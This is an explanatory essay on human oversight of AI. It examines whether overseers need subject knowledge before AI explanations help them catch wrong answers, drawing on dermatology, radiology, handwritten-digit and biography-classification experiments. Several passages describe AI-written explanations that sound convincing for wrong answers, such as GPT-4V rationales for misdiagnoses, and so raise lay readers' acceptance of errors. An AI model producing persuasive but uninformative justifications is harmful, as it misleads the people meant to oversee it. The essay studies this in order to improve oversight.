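# How much subject knowledge people need before AI explanations help them oversee AI

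## Explanations, overseers and how usefulness is measured

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor what an AI system produces and step in when something goes wrong. These overseers must accept, reject or further check each answer, and they often receive an explanation with it. An explanation is anything that shows why the system gave the answer or lets a person check it, such as a coloured map over an X-ray, a set of similar cases or a few lines of written reasoning. It is meant to help overseers tell right answers from wrong ones better than they could without it. Researchers disagree about how much overseers must already know about the subject for explanations to help.

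Suppose an app names the species of a bird in a photograph and draws boxes around the parts that resemble birds in its training photographs, including the feet. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) collected people's reactions to explanations like this, and one participant remarked that "very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet". Someone who knows this can discount the box around the feet and, if the feet are the main match, has a reason to doubt the answer. A beginner who checks the same box, perhaps carefully, sees that the feet do look alike and becomes more confident in an answer that may be wrong, without knowing that feet rarely distinguish one species from another.

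Experiments have found this contrast. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a bird-classification experiment in which incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, especially among non-experts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports a similar split between lay people and experienced physicians in dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues.

### Using advice and overseeing an AI

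In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They separate a task layer, where someone does the work with the AI, from an oversight layer, where someone monitors that work and intervenes when needed. In their example, a radiologist who reads head scans with an AI tool works in the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits those readings works in the oversight layer, as does a safety officer who looks for changes in the tool's performance over time. One person can hold both roles, as when a radiologist using the tool overrides a wrong output and reports the pattern.

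Most experiments on explanations test only the step the two roles share, in which one person sees one answer and decides whether to accept it. We therefore learn little from them about whether anyone would notice a system slowly getting worse over months, or have the authority to switch it off. But that step matters for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems that are better at the task than they are.

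### Kinds of explanation

The simplest thing an AI can add to its answer is a confidence score, the probability it assigns to that answer or to each possible one. A score gives no reasons, so it belongs with the prediction in the baseline against which explanations are compared. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that a prediction with its confidence is a stronger baseline than a prediction alone. In their experiment, people verified claims about contracts, and neither highlighted passages nor influential training examples improved on that baseline.

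Heat maps show which parts of an image the model's answer depends on. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made theirs by blacking out a 20-by-20-pixel square, recording how much the model's score for its answer changed, then moving the square ten pixels and repeating. They gave the strongest colours to the areas with the largest changes. The reader has to know already whether those areas should matter.

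Feature weights do a similar job for data in columns, such as income and debts in a loan application. Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the two best-known methods. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies nearest the original most. SHAP borrows from game theory and shares out the model's score among the features. With n features in all, the share of feature i is

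φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and f is the model's output when it has only the features in brackets. Take an invented loan model that gives 0.50 with no information, 0.70 with income alone, 0.40 with debts alone and 0.64 with both. Adding income raises the score by 0.20 in one order and by 0.24 in the other, so income gets the average, +0.22. Debts get −0.08 by the same reasoning, and the two shares sum to the total change of 0.14. The same survey covers counterfactual explanations, which give a small change to the input that would have produced a different output.

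Explanations based on similar past cases show examples from the system's training data that resemble the new case. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, gave 96 people such explanations for handwritten digits, some in familiar numerals and some in those of the Kannada script of southern India. People's response times and their judgements of what was correct and helpful differed greatly between the familiar and unfamiliar numerals. This makes sense because a reader who does not know which strokes distinguish two numerals cannot tell which similarities matter.

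Language models can now easily write a few sentences in support of any answer. Some systems also attach sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built a dermatology assistant that displays passages from guidelines and textbooks next to its answer (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Prose is the easiest format for a newcomer to follow, but it can persuade without informing. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) discusses "placebic" and "empty" explanations, which contain nothing useful and convince people by looking informative.

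### What the reader knows

Three kinds of knowledge could help someone use these explanations, and experiments often fail to separate them. Subject knowledge is training and experience in the field that the answer concerns, such as dermatology or contract law. Skill at the exact task is narrower. An emergency physician knows a lot of medicine but has less specialised training in reading chest X-rays than a radiologist. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* gained some of it by using their tool. They learned which findings it often got wrong and rechecked those more carefully. Because AI literacy is separate from subject knowledge, organisations can recruit overseers from two groups, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) identifies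 as experts in the subject and people trained to detect AI failures.

Studies rarely measure people's knowledge directly. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) sorted 222 physicians by discipline, comparing radiologists, as task experts, with internal and emergency medicine physicians. The radiologists also rated their own AI knowledge higher, so it is hard to tell which kind of knowledge affected the results. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, groups readers by years of experience (under five, five to nine, ten or more). Other studies often use participants with no expertise to measure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right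 times, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. Where researchers did record skill, they mostly relied on self-reports. One way to test a self-report, used in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is to subtract the number of questions a person got right from the number they expected to get right.

The measures can disagree because each reflects something different. A job title reflects past training, years of practice may include years spent on other tasks, and a written test may leave out the perceptual skill needed to read scans. In a mammography study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, junior residents working without AI found 56.9% of cancers, senior residents 55.4% and consultants 68.5%. The senior residents raised fewer false alarms than the juniors, so their overall accuracy was almost the same (76.1% against 75.8%).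 A researcher who ranked these readers by grade would expect a larger difference in accuracy between junior and senior residents.

Unaided accuracy, or how often a person gets the task right without the AI, seems to be the best measure of skill because it comes from the task itself, but using the same cases to measure both skill and the gain from AI can exaggerate how much weaker people benefit. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. When the same cases were used for both measurements, weaker readers appeared to gain much more. A reader who has bad luck on some unaided cases looks weak, then seems to improve when the luck evens out. With separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Years of experience, specialisation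 in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict the gain either. The assistance consisted of AI predictions, so the result does not settle who benefits from explanations, but any claim that the weakest readers gain most should be checked for this artefact.

### Two acceptance rates

An explanation is usable for a given reader if it helps that reader tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones better than the prediction alone does. Let r be the share of the AI's right answers that the reader accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers that the reader accepts. A perfect overseer has r = 1 and w = 0. If r and w rise by the same amount, the reader has become more willing to accept answers but no better at telling which are right.

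For a yes/no task and an AI that is right with probability p, the accuracy of the reader and the AI together is

accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)(1 − w)

The first term covers right answers that the reader accepts. The second covers wrong answers that the reader rejects, because rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question leaves the right one. In an invented example, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a reader who sees only its prediction has r = 0.9 and w = 0.5. Out of 1,000 cases, the reader accepts 720 of the 800 right answers and rejects 100 of the 200 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 82%. A persuasive explanation raises r to 0.98 and w to 0.9. The reader then accepts 784 right answers but rejects only 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 80.4% even though agreement with the AI rises from 82% to 96.4%.

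| Invented reader | r | w | Accuracy if p = 0.8 | Accuracy if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | 0.90 | 0.50 | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.98 | 0.90 | 80.4% | 93.6% |

In the last column, where the AI is more accurate, the same change in behaviour raises accuracy by 5.6 points, even though the reader goes from catching half of the AI's errors to catching one in ten. When both rates rise, accuracy improves if r rises by more than (1 − p)/p times the rise in w. That multiple is a quarter at p = 0.8 and about a nineteenth at p = 0.95. So the more accurate the AI, the more an explanation can weaken error-catching before average accuracy falls.

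Open-ended tasks are harder to oversee because rejecting a wrong answer does not supply the right one. The second term must then be multiplied by the chance that a reader who rejects a wrong answer finds the correct one. Cohen and colleagues built this into their measure of "error recovery", which counts only cases where the person rejects the AI's wrong answer and picks the right one. In visual puzzles with eight options, people who saw written reasoning agreed with 84.2% of right AI answers and recovered from 16.2% of wrong ones. People who saw probabilities agreed with 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%, though with 20 people per group the differences between formats were not statistically significant. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, written reasoning raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and recovery from 27.5% to 47.5%. The explanations helped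 on both measures here, but people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

Over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI answers that the person would have avoided alone or could have caught, accounts for only part of a high w. As Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues point out, people may also agree with a wrong answer because they would have given it anyway. Many experiments therefore have participants answer alone first, see the AI's answer, and then revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that even this design can't measure reliance when the first answer already matched the AI's, so researchers compute the rates from the disagreements. Where participants gave no first answer, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by comparing them with a control group that worked without AI.

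### Why trust ratings and average accuracy fall short

Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* that most evaluations concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. But a rating of trust in the system doesn't separate trust in its right answers from trust in its wrong ones, and the invented reader above might well report more trust after the persuasive explanation. People's confidence in their own decisions is no more reliable as a measure. Cohen and colleagues had 27 students solve puzzles in stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence changed only after the explanation, rising from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability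 in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. They found that 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis, and that half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanation formats.

Counting how often people follow the AI does not help much either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that if an AI is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they follow.

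Average accuracy is a better measure, but it can still hide the failure that matters most to an overseer. The 46 physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues improved their average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with the dermatology assistant. In cases where a physician started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who judged that a citation supported the assistant kept theirs in 8 of 23. This difference was not visible in the average. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings determined the groups, so the comparison cannot prove that the citations caused the difference. Some study designs cannot detect such a problem. In the X-ray study, Gaube and colleagues showed physicians only correct advice, so their results provide evidence about r but none about w.

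There are three competing views on what this means for choosing overseers. One is that an explanation helps only readers who already know the subject, because noticing a bad reason takes knowledge from outside the explanation. Another is that a good explanation supplies enough of that knowledge for less trained people to do the checking. A third is that the explanation and its presentation matter more than the reader's training. These views differ on where the ability to reject wrong answers comes from, and on whether expertise still protects a reader when the explanation is both wrong and convincing. In practice, they also differ on whether an organisation that wants better oversight should first change the people or what those people see.

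## The view that only people who know the subject can use an explanation

Dermatologists who look at a photograph of a mole usually form an opinion before they read an AI's explanation, then check whether the explanation fits that opinion. Beginners have no opinion to compare it with. They read the explanation to find out what to think, so a bad one doesn't conflict with anything they already believe.

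In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) interpret their results as suggesting that lay people use an explanation to form a belief, while physicians use it to check a hypothesis they already hold. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as saying that clinicians check the AI against their own training, "so a bad explanation gets caught".

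A more general reason to expect this comes from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), which draws on theoretical work that separates how a model makes a decision from how people ought to make it. Heat maps and feature weights show only how the model made it. To find an error, readers must know for themselves which features matter and in which direction each should push the answer, because more detail about the model doesn't supply that knowledge.

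Probability makes the argument more exact. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, and its explanation convinces a given reader with probability a when the answer is right and b when it is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an answer with a convincing explanation is right is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If a and b are equal, this reduces to p, and the reader has learned nothing from the explanation about whether the answer is right. In an invented example, an AI is right 80% of the time, and a specialist finds its explanations convincing for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the answer is right to 92%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 36%, so the specialist should reject answers with unconvincing explanations. A beginner finds the explanations convincing for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. For the beginner,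 the chance that the answer is right is 81% after a convincing explanation and 67% after an unconvincing one, so the beginner should accept the answer in both cases.

Beginners who knew they couldn't judge an explanation would ignore it, so it would neither help nor harm them. It harms them when they treat being convinced as strong evidence that the AI is right and give up correct doubts.

### How a novice can choose between experts

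Philosophers described this problem before anyone tested it with AI. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagines a novice who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Both experts' arguments rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot check. The novice may also be unable to judge whether those statements would support the conclusion if they were true.

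Goldman still sees ways for a novice to judge between two experts. Besides weighing their arguments, the novice can consider whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert's competence, whether either has an interest in the outcome, and how often each has been right before. Past results are especially useful because a novice can sometimes check them directly. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens when an astronomer predicted.

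A novice can also watch how the experts argue and notice, for instance, that only one of them answers every objection. Goldman is wary of this evidence because a practised speaker can sound well informed without being so. This concern is stronger for language models, which write fluently in support of both right and wrong answers.

Most of the evidence on Goldman's list lies outside the explanation. Someone who knows how often an AI has been right can use that record to judge a prediction without an explanation, and for a novice the explanation may add nothing. A track record helps people choose between two systems, but it has a serious limit for an overseer because it gives every answer of the same kind from one system the same probability of being right. To find the wrong answers, an overseer needs evidence that differs from case to case, and an explanation would provide it only to a reader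 who can judge the explanation.

### Lay people and skin images

Xu and colleagues ran the largest direct test of these ideas, with separate experiments on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people decided whether a photograph showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 images, chosen so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. They first took a short lesson on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time. They also answered two practice questions, so they were beginners with a little teaching.

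The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and the other three also saw either a heat map, three similar images with the same label, or a written explanation. Half the people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Only they have an unaided score, so the changes in accuracy must be calculated from their answers, roughly 80 people per format.

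The researchers' own classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles both images and text, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V the image and the diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reasons to a lay person in short bullet points, following the ABCDE rule and listing only criteria it was certain of. The explanations therefore gave reasons for the classifier's diagnosis but did not record how the classifier had reached it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

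The lay people were right 69.7% of the time without help and 75.8% of the time with the AI. The table shows the change in accuracy for each format, in percentage points, and includes the physicians' overall gains for later comparison.

| Format | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, overall | Physicians, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
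| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

For lay people, each format that raised accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. The overall gain depends on how often each happens. With an AI that is right in ten cases out of 12, or 83.3%, the written explanation gives

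0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 = 11.2 − 3.5 = 7.7 points

The same sum for the bare prediction gives 4.7, which matches the reported 4.8 apart from rounding. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 more when it was wrong. It therefore has the higher average only if

4.8p > 6.5(1 − p), which means p > 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%

By the same arithmetic, the bare prediction helps lay people do better than they would alone only if the AI is right more than about 63% of the time. When the AI is that accurate, the written explanation gives a higher average accuracy than the bare prediction, so an organisation that looked only at average accuracy would choose the explanation. But the explanation was not usable for lay people by the definition used here, because it made them slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.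 It raised their acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones.

The 58% is a rough estimate. Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.183 and p = 0.108). The combined gap of 11.3 points was significant (p = 0.032), but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 21.6. The calculation also assumes that people would react to each answer the same way if the AI were wrong more often, but people who kept noticing errors might well become more careful.

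The main figures did not change when *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The abstract listed by Stanford University has the same participant numbers. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same 13.4-point gain, 21.1-point loss, and 14.6-point loss for the prediction alone from the published version.

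One of the errors shows how the written explanations misled people. The classifier labelled a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks abnormal but is not melanoma, as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match. This was roughly true, and asymmetry is on the checklist the lay people had just learned, but they did not know that a harmless mole can also be asymmetrical. Xu and colleagues found that the written explanations rarely included made-up features. More often, they cited real criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly, which is harder for a beginner to catch.

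Lay people also seemed unable to tell good explanations from poor ones. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and for how well it could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people gained 9 to 12 points more from written text than from heat maps or similar images of equally low quality. They benefited because the answer happened to be right. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, so a supervisor could not have relied on lay readers' doubts to find the mistakes.

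### What the physicians had to lose

The physicians had a harder task. They looked at images of skin disease and entered up to three diagnoses, with help from an auto-complete list of 445 conditions. Most of the images showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any of the four formats. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the bad advice.

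The physicians' low starting accuracy makes this conclusion doubtful. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. If that rate held for the cases the AI got wrong, copying every wrong answer would have lowered their accuracy on those cases by only 11.5 points. The lay people started near 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen about six times as far.

In the other 885 cases, over-reliance would not change the accuracy figures. A physician who first typed psoriasis and then switched to the AI's wrong answer, Lyme disease, would count as wrong both times. This can't happen on a yes/no question, because a person who switches to the wrong answer must have started with the right one. The near-zero change in physicians' accuracy is therefore compatible with both strong resistance to the AI's wrong answers and a good deal of copying.

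The physicians seem to have been generally reluctant to follow the AI. With its help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, but copying the AI every time would have made them right in about 79%. Some of them probably listed the AI's suggestion second or third, since one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60% of cases. But physicians who so often don't put the AI's right answers first will also avoid some of its wrong ones, even if they have no special ability to tell the two apart.

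The physicians' low starting accuracy is also a problem for the proposed mechanism. They may well have had a diagnosis in mind when they read the explanation, but in this experiment it was wrong almost nine times in ten, and checking an explanation against a wrong diagnosis is not a reliable way to find errors. The 11.5% accuracy is little guide to how these physicians perform in a clinic, because the images came without a patient history or a physical examination. But it does suggest that the cases in this experiment were too hard for the physicians' knowledge to help them in the way Xu and colleagues propose.

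We can't conclude from the difference between formats that explanations hinder people who know the subject. Zewe writes that clinicians did best with only the model's prediction, and their average gain was larger that way, at 25.8 points against 17.7 with written explanations. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each, and the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4.4-point advantage.

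We also cannot conclude that explanations help. If knowledgeable readers can use them, the physicians should have done better with explanations than with the prediction alone, but no format had this effect on their first diagnosis. The best sign of a benefit is that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without the AI (0.08). This did not make the physicians themselves more accurate, but it could be valuable in oversight, where an unsure reviewer can ask for a second opinion.

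A study of specialists gives better evidence that knowledge makes explanations useful. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (p = 0.013). Balanced accuracy averages the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles identified correctly. The gain was small and uneven. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Dermatologists know far more about skin than primary care physicians do, so the usefulness of explanations may differ between kinds of expert as well as between experts and the public.

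### Physicians and students on the same images

The lay people and physicians did different tasks, so comparing them mixes the effects of expertise and task difficulty. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and compared how many people in each group were "deferential", which they defined as getting answers right only when the AI was right.

After adjustment for age, experience and other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was 7.3 points lower among people who reported more knowledge of skin disease than among those who reported less (p = 0.005). These comparisons are better evidence for the view than the comparison with lay people, because everyone faced the same kind of case with the same AI. Higher scores on a three-question reasoning test also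 went with less deference, so subject knowledge may not be the only thing that protects people from deferring.

However, this definition can count people as deferential even if they never followed the AI. If the AI is wrong on two cases, a physician who ignores it and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each image has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting both wrong, and so will usually count as deferential. A lay person who ignores the AI and is right 69.7% of the time on the yes/no task has only a 9% chance of getting both wrong.

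So the label partly measures inability, because students who know less than physicians will fail more often on the images that the AI gets wrong, whether or not they pay attention to it. The same flaw affects another of the paper's findings, that deferential people were less accurate without the AI. Among lay people, the deferential scored 65.8% and the rest 72.5%, but a definition that selects people for failing certain images will tend to select weaker performers. Counting how often people switched from their own diagnosis to the AI's wrong one would avoid this problem, and the typed answers should make that possible.

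The students were more deferential than the physicians on average, but the data don't show protection growing steadily with experience. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, nevertheless describes physicians' resilience as rising directly with clinical experience. In the regression, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were deferential less often than those with one to three years, by 16.4 points. People with less than one year, five to ten years or more than 20 years did not differ reliably from the group with one to three years.

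A similar pattern appears outside medicine. Chen and colleagues cite research by Cheng and Chouldechova on child welfare caseworkers who could consult an algorithm's risk scores. Less experienced caseworkers' decisions followed the scores more closely, while senior caseworkers tended to investigate further. The scores came without explanations, so the difference may reflect how experienced people treat advice of any kind.

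### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Comparisons between professionals and the public have another weakness, which is that the groups differ in more than subject knowledge. Physicians, for example, also differ from lay people in education, motivation and habits of reasoning. Ford and Keane avoided this problem by having the same 96 people judge an AI's readings of both familiar and Kannada numerals, so each person took part as both an expert and a beginner.

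Each half contained 21 images of handwritten digits. The AI had read 12 correctly and nine incorrectly, and people saw three similar images with each reading. Before starting, they also saw a labeled standard version of every numeral, so they could compare shapes in both scripts. But they lacked a sense of how much a handwritten Kannada numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. English speakers know from years of reading other people's handwriting that a 2 may or may not have a loop at the bottom.

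People rated each reading on a five-point scale from wrong to right. They recognised almost every correct reading of a familiar numeral and 90% of the correct readings in Kannada. The difference was much larger for the AI's errors, of which they identified 77% with familiar numerals and 43% with Kannada. The average rating for an error was 2.15 with familiar numerals and 3.15 with Kannada, just on the "correct" side of the midpoint.

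The lack of knowledge thus reduced accuracy most on errors, where an overseer most needs to be accurate. People spent about 15.4 seconds on an error in either script, so they did not slow down to compensate. They rated the explanations of errors slightly more helpful on average in Kannada (3.71) than in the familiar script (3.49), although they caught far fewer of the errors in Kannada.

Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not improve people's ability to find errors in the unfamiliar script, but their experiment can't establish this because everyone saw the examples. Without them, the 43% might have been lower or higher. The experiment does show that, even with examples, people were far less accurate with the unfamiliar script than with numerals they knew.

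Earlier work by Kenny and colleagues, which Ford and Keane describe, did include a group without explanations, but only for the familiar numerals. People who saw similar images judged the AI's errors to be less wrong than the group without explanations did, but still recognised them as errors. Even lifelong readers of these numerals shifted a little towards the AI's answer when they saw examples that supported it, though their knowledge seems to have limited the shift.

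### Easy and hard cases

The same person also knows more about some cases than others. A general physician may recognise eczema at a glance but fail to recognise a rare lymphoma. If explanations help only people who already know the answer, they should help the same reader on some cases and not on others.

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 participants, who read short biographies and chose each subject's profession from teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. An AI suggested an answer. For about half the participants, the display also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against that answer.

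The researchers concentrated on 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly. To measure how hard each one was, they had people classify it without the AI and recorded m, the share who chose the most common answer. They converted this into a difficulty score

d = 1 − (m − 0.2) / 0.8

With five professions to choose from, m is at least 0.2, so d is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people are spread evenly among the professions. For the 14 biographies, d ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people gave the same answer, to 0.66, where 47% did.

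On the easiest biographies, people who saw the highlighted words agreed with the AI's errors less often than people who saw only its answer. As the biographies became harder, agreement with the errors rose in both groups, but it rose faster among those who saw highlights. On the hardest biographies, those who saw highlights tended to agree with the errors slightly more often than those who didn't. The change in the effect of highlights with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118).

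Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against. Suppose a biography mentions both teaching and research, and the highlights show that the AI relied on "students" when it chose teacher. A reader who is sure the person is a professor can see that the AI gave too much weight to one word, but the same highlight gives a reader torn between the two a reason to choose teacher.

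If this is right, explanations are most useful to the people who need the AI least, but they might still be worth having. Zhang and colleagues propose using them where an AI makes large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation, and human supervisors look for mistakes. The supervisors could make any one of these decisions themselves, but not all of them. This is one of the more realistic uses of explanations in oversight, and it would require supervisors who find most of the cases easy.

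However, a case can be difficult even for people who know the subject. Two specialists may disagree about it because the evidence is ambiguous, and more study would not settle the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues distinguish difficulty from lack of knowledge when discussing an experiment by Wang and Yin, in which participants knew more about one task than the other. Explanations of how much each feature contributed to the AI's output helped people rely on the AI at the right times only in the task they knew more about. That result fits the view, but the two tasks also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't establish that knowledge made the difference.

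The experiment by Zhang and colleagues also has limits. It used only 14 biographies and one kind of explanation. When the biographies were grouped into easy, medium and hard, the two displays did not differ significantly within any group in how much they raised agreement with the AI's answer, compared with people working alone. Knowing the answer also did not fully protect people from the AI's errors, since even on the easiest biographies they agreed with a wrong answer more often when the AI suggested it than when they worked alone.

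### The intuitions people use to reject an answer

None of these experiments recorded what people were thinking when they rejected an answer. Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting Americans' incomes from personal data or guessing professions from biographies. The researchers use "intuition" to mean any belief or rule of thumb that people bring to a decision from knowledge or experience.

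Participants overrode the AI in three ways. Some had a strong sense of the right answer and kept to it. Others found that the explanation relied on a feature they thought irrelevant, or gave a feature the wrong weight. Participants also rejected answers when they expected the AI to be unreliable on that kind of case, for example because it lacked important information.

Only the route through features closely matches the idea of a knowledgeable reader who tests an explanation. People with a strong sense of the answer could have rejected the AI's suggestion without any explanation. Expecting the AI to fail on certain cases depends at least partly on AI literacy, and most of these participants had plenty of it. About 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning, and 73% had graduate degrees. Ordinary users might rely on such expectations less often.

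Chen and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected how people could judge the AI's predictions. With feature weights or highlighted words, participants made no better decisions than they had made alone, and they accepted more of the AI's errors. Other explanations showed two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. With these, participants accepted fewer errors and made better decisions than they had made alone or than the AI made.

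The correct answers probably account for much of that difference. In the skin-image experiment, the similar images all had the same label as the AI's prediction, so they could only support it. A past case that shows the AI's prediction beside the correct answer can reveal that the AI got a very similar case wrong. It also gives readers facts about the subject that they may not have known. Chen and colleagues report that participants used such cases to form new intuitions about which features mattered. If people can learn some of what they need while reading an explanation, they may not have to know all of it beforehand.

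## The view that explanations let less trained people do the checking

People can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a long series of trial divisions, but confirming the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. An overseer who can multiply can therefore check an AI's answer without knowing how to factor.

The case for letting less trained people oversee an AI is that explanations can make its answers easier to check. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice to give before moving out, and an AI answers 60 days. The tenant can do little to check that answer if the AI says nothing else. If the AI also quotes the clause in the lease, the tenant can find and read it without having studied contract law. The explanation only has to supply the part of the subject that this answer depends on.

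How well this works depends on the task. A person can check a route through a maze by following the line and seeing whether it crosses a wall. Checking a cited passage takes a little more knowledge, because the reader has to understand the passage and may not know about another clause that overrides it.

Some steps in a worked solution take more subject knowledge to check than others. In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people saw a chatbot calculate the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 newtons. The correct version divided force by mass and got 2 metres per second squared. The incorrect version stated that acceleration equals mass times force and got 8. The multiplication is easy to check, but to see the mistake, a reader has to remember Newton's second law or notice that the formula would make a heavier block speed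 up faster under the same force.

The argument is weakest for judgements that rest on trained perception. Lay people in the dermatology experiments could see whether a mole was asymmetrical. But deciding whether the asymmetry suggests cancer takes the same trained eye as making the diagnosis, so checking the explanation is about as hard as judging the mole.

### Whether people bother to check

Explanations that make an AI's answers easier to check help only if people use them to check. Earlier experiments had often found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, and some researchers blamed biases in how people think. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh effort against benefits. They can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, solve the task alone, or use the explanation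 to check the answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if checking the answer with it takes much less effort than solving the task alone.

A simplified version of this account is that checking is worth the effort when

(1 − p) · q · B > c

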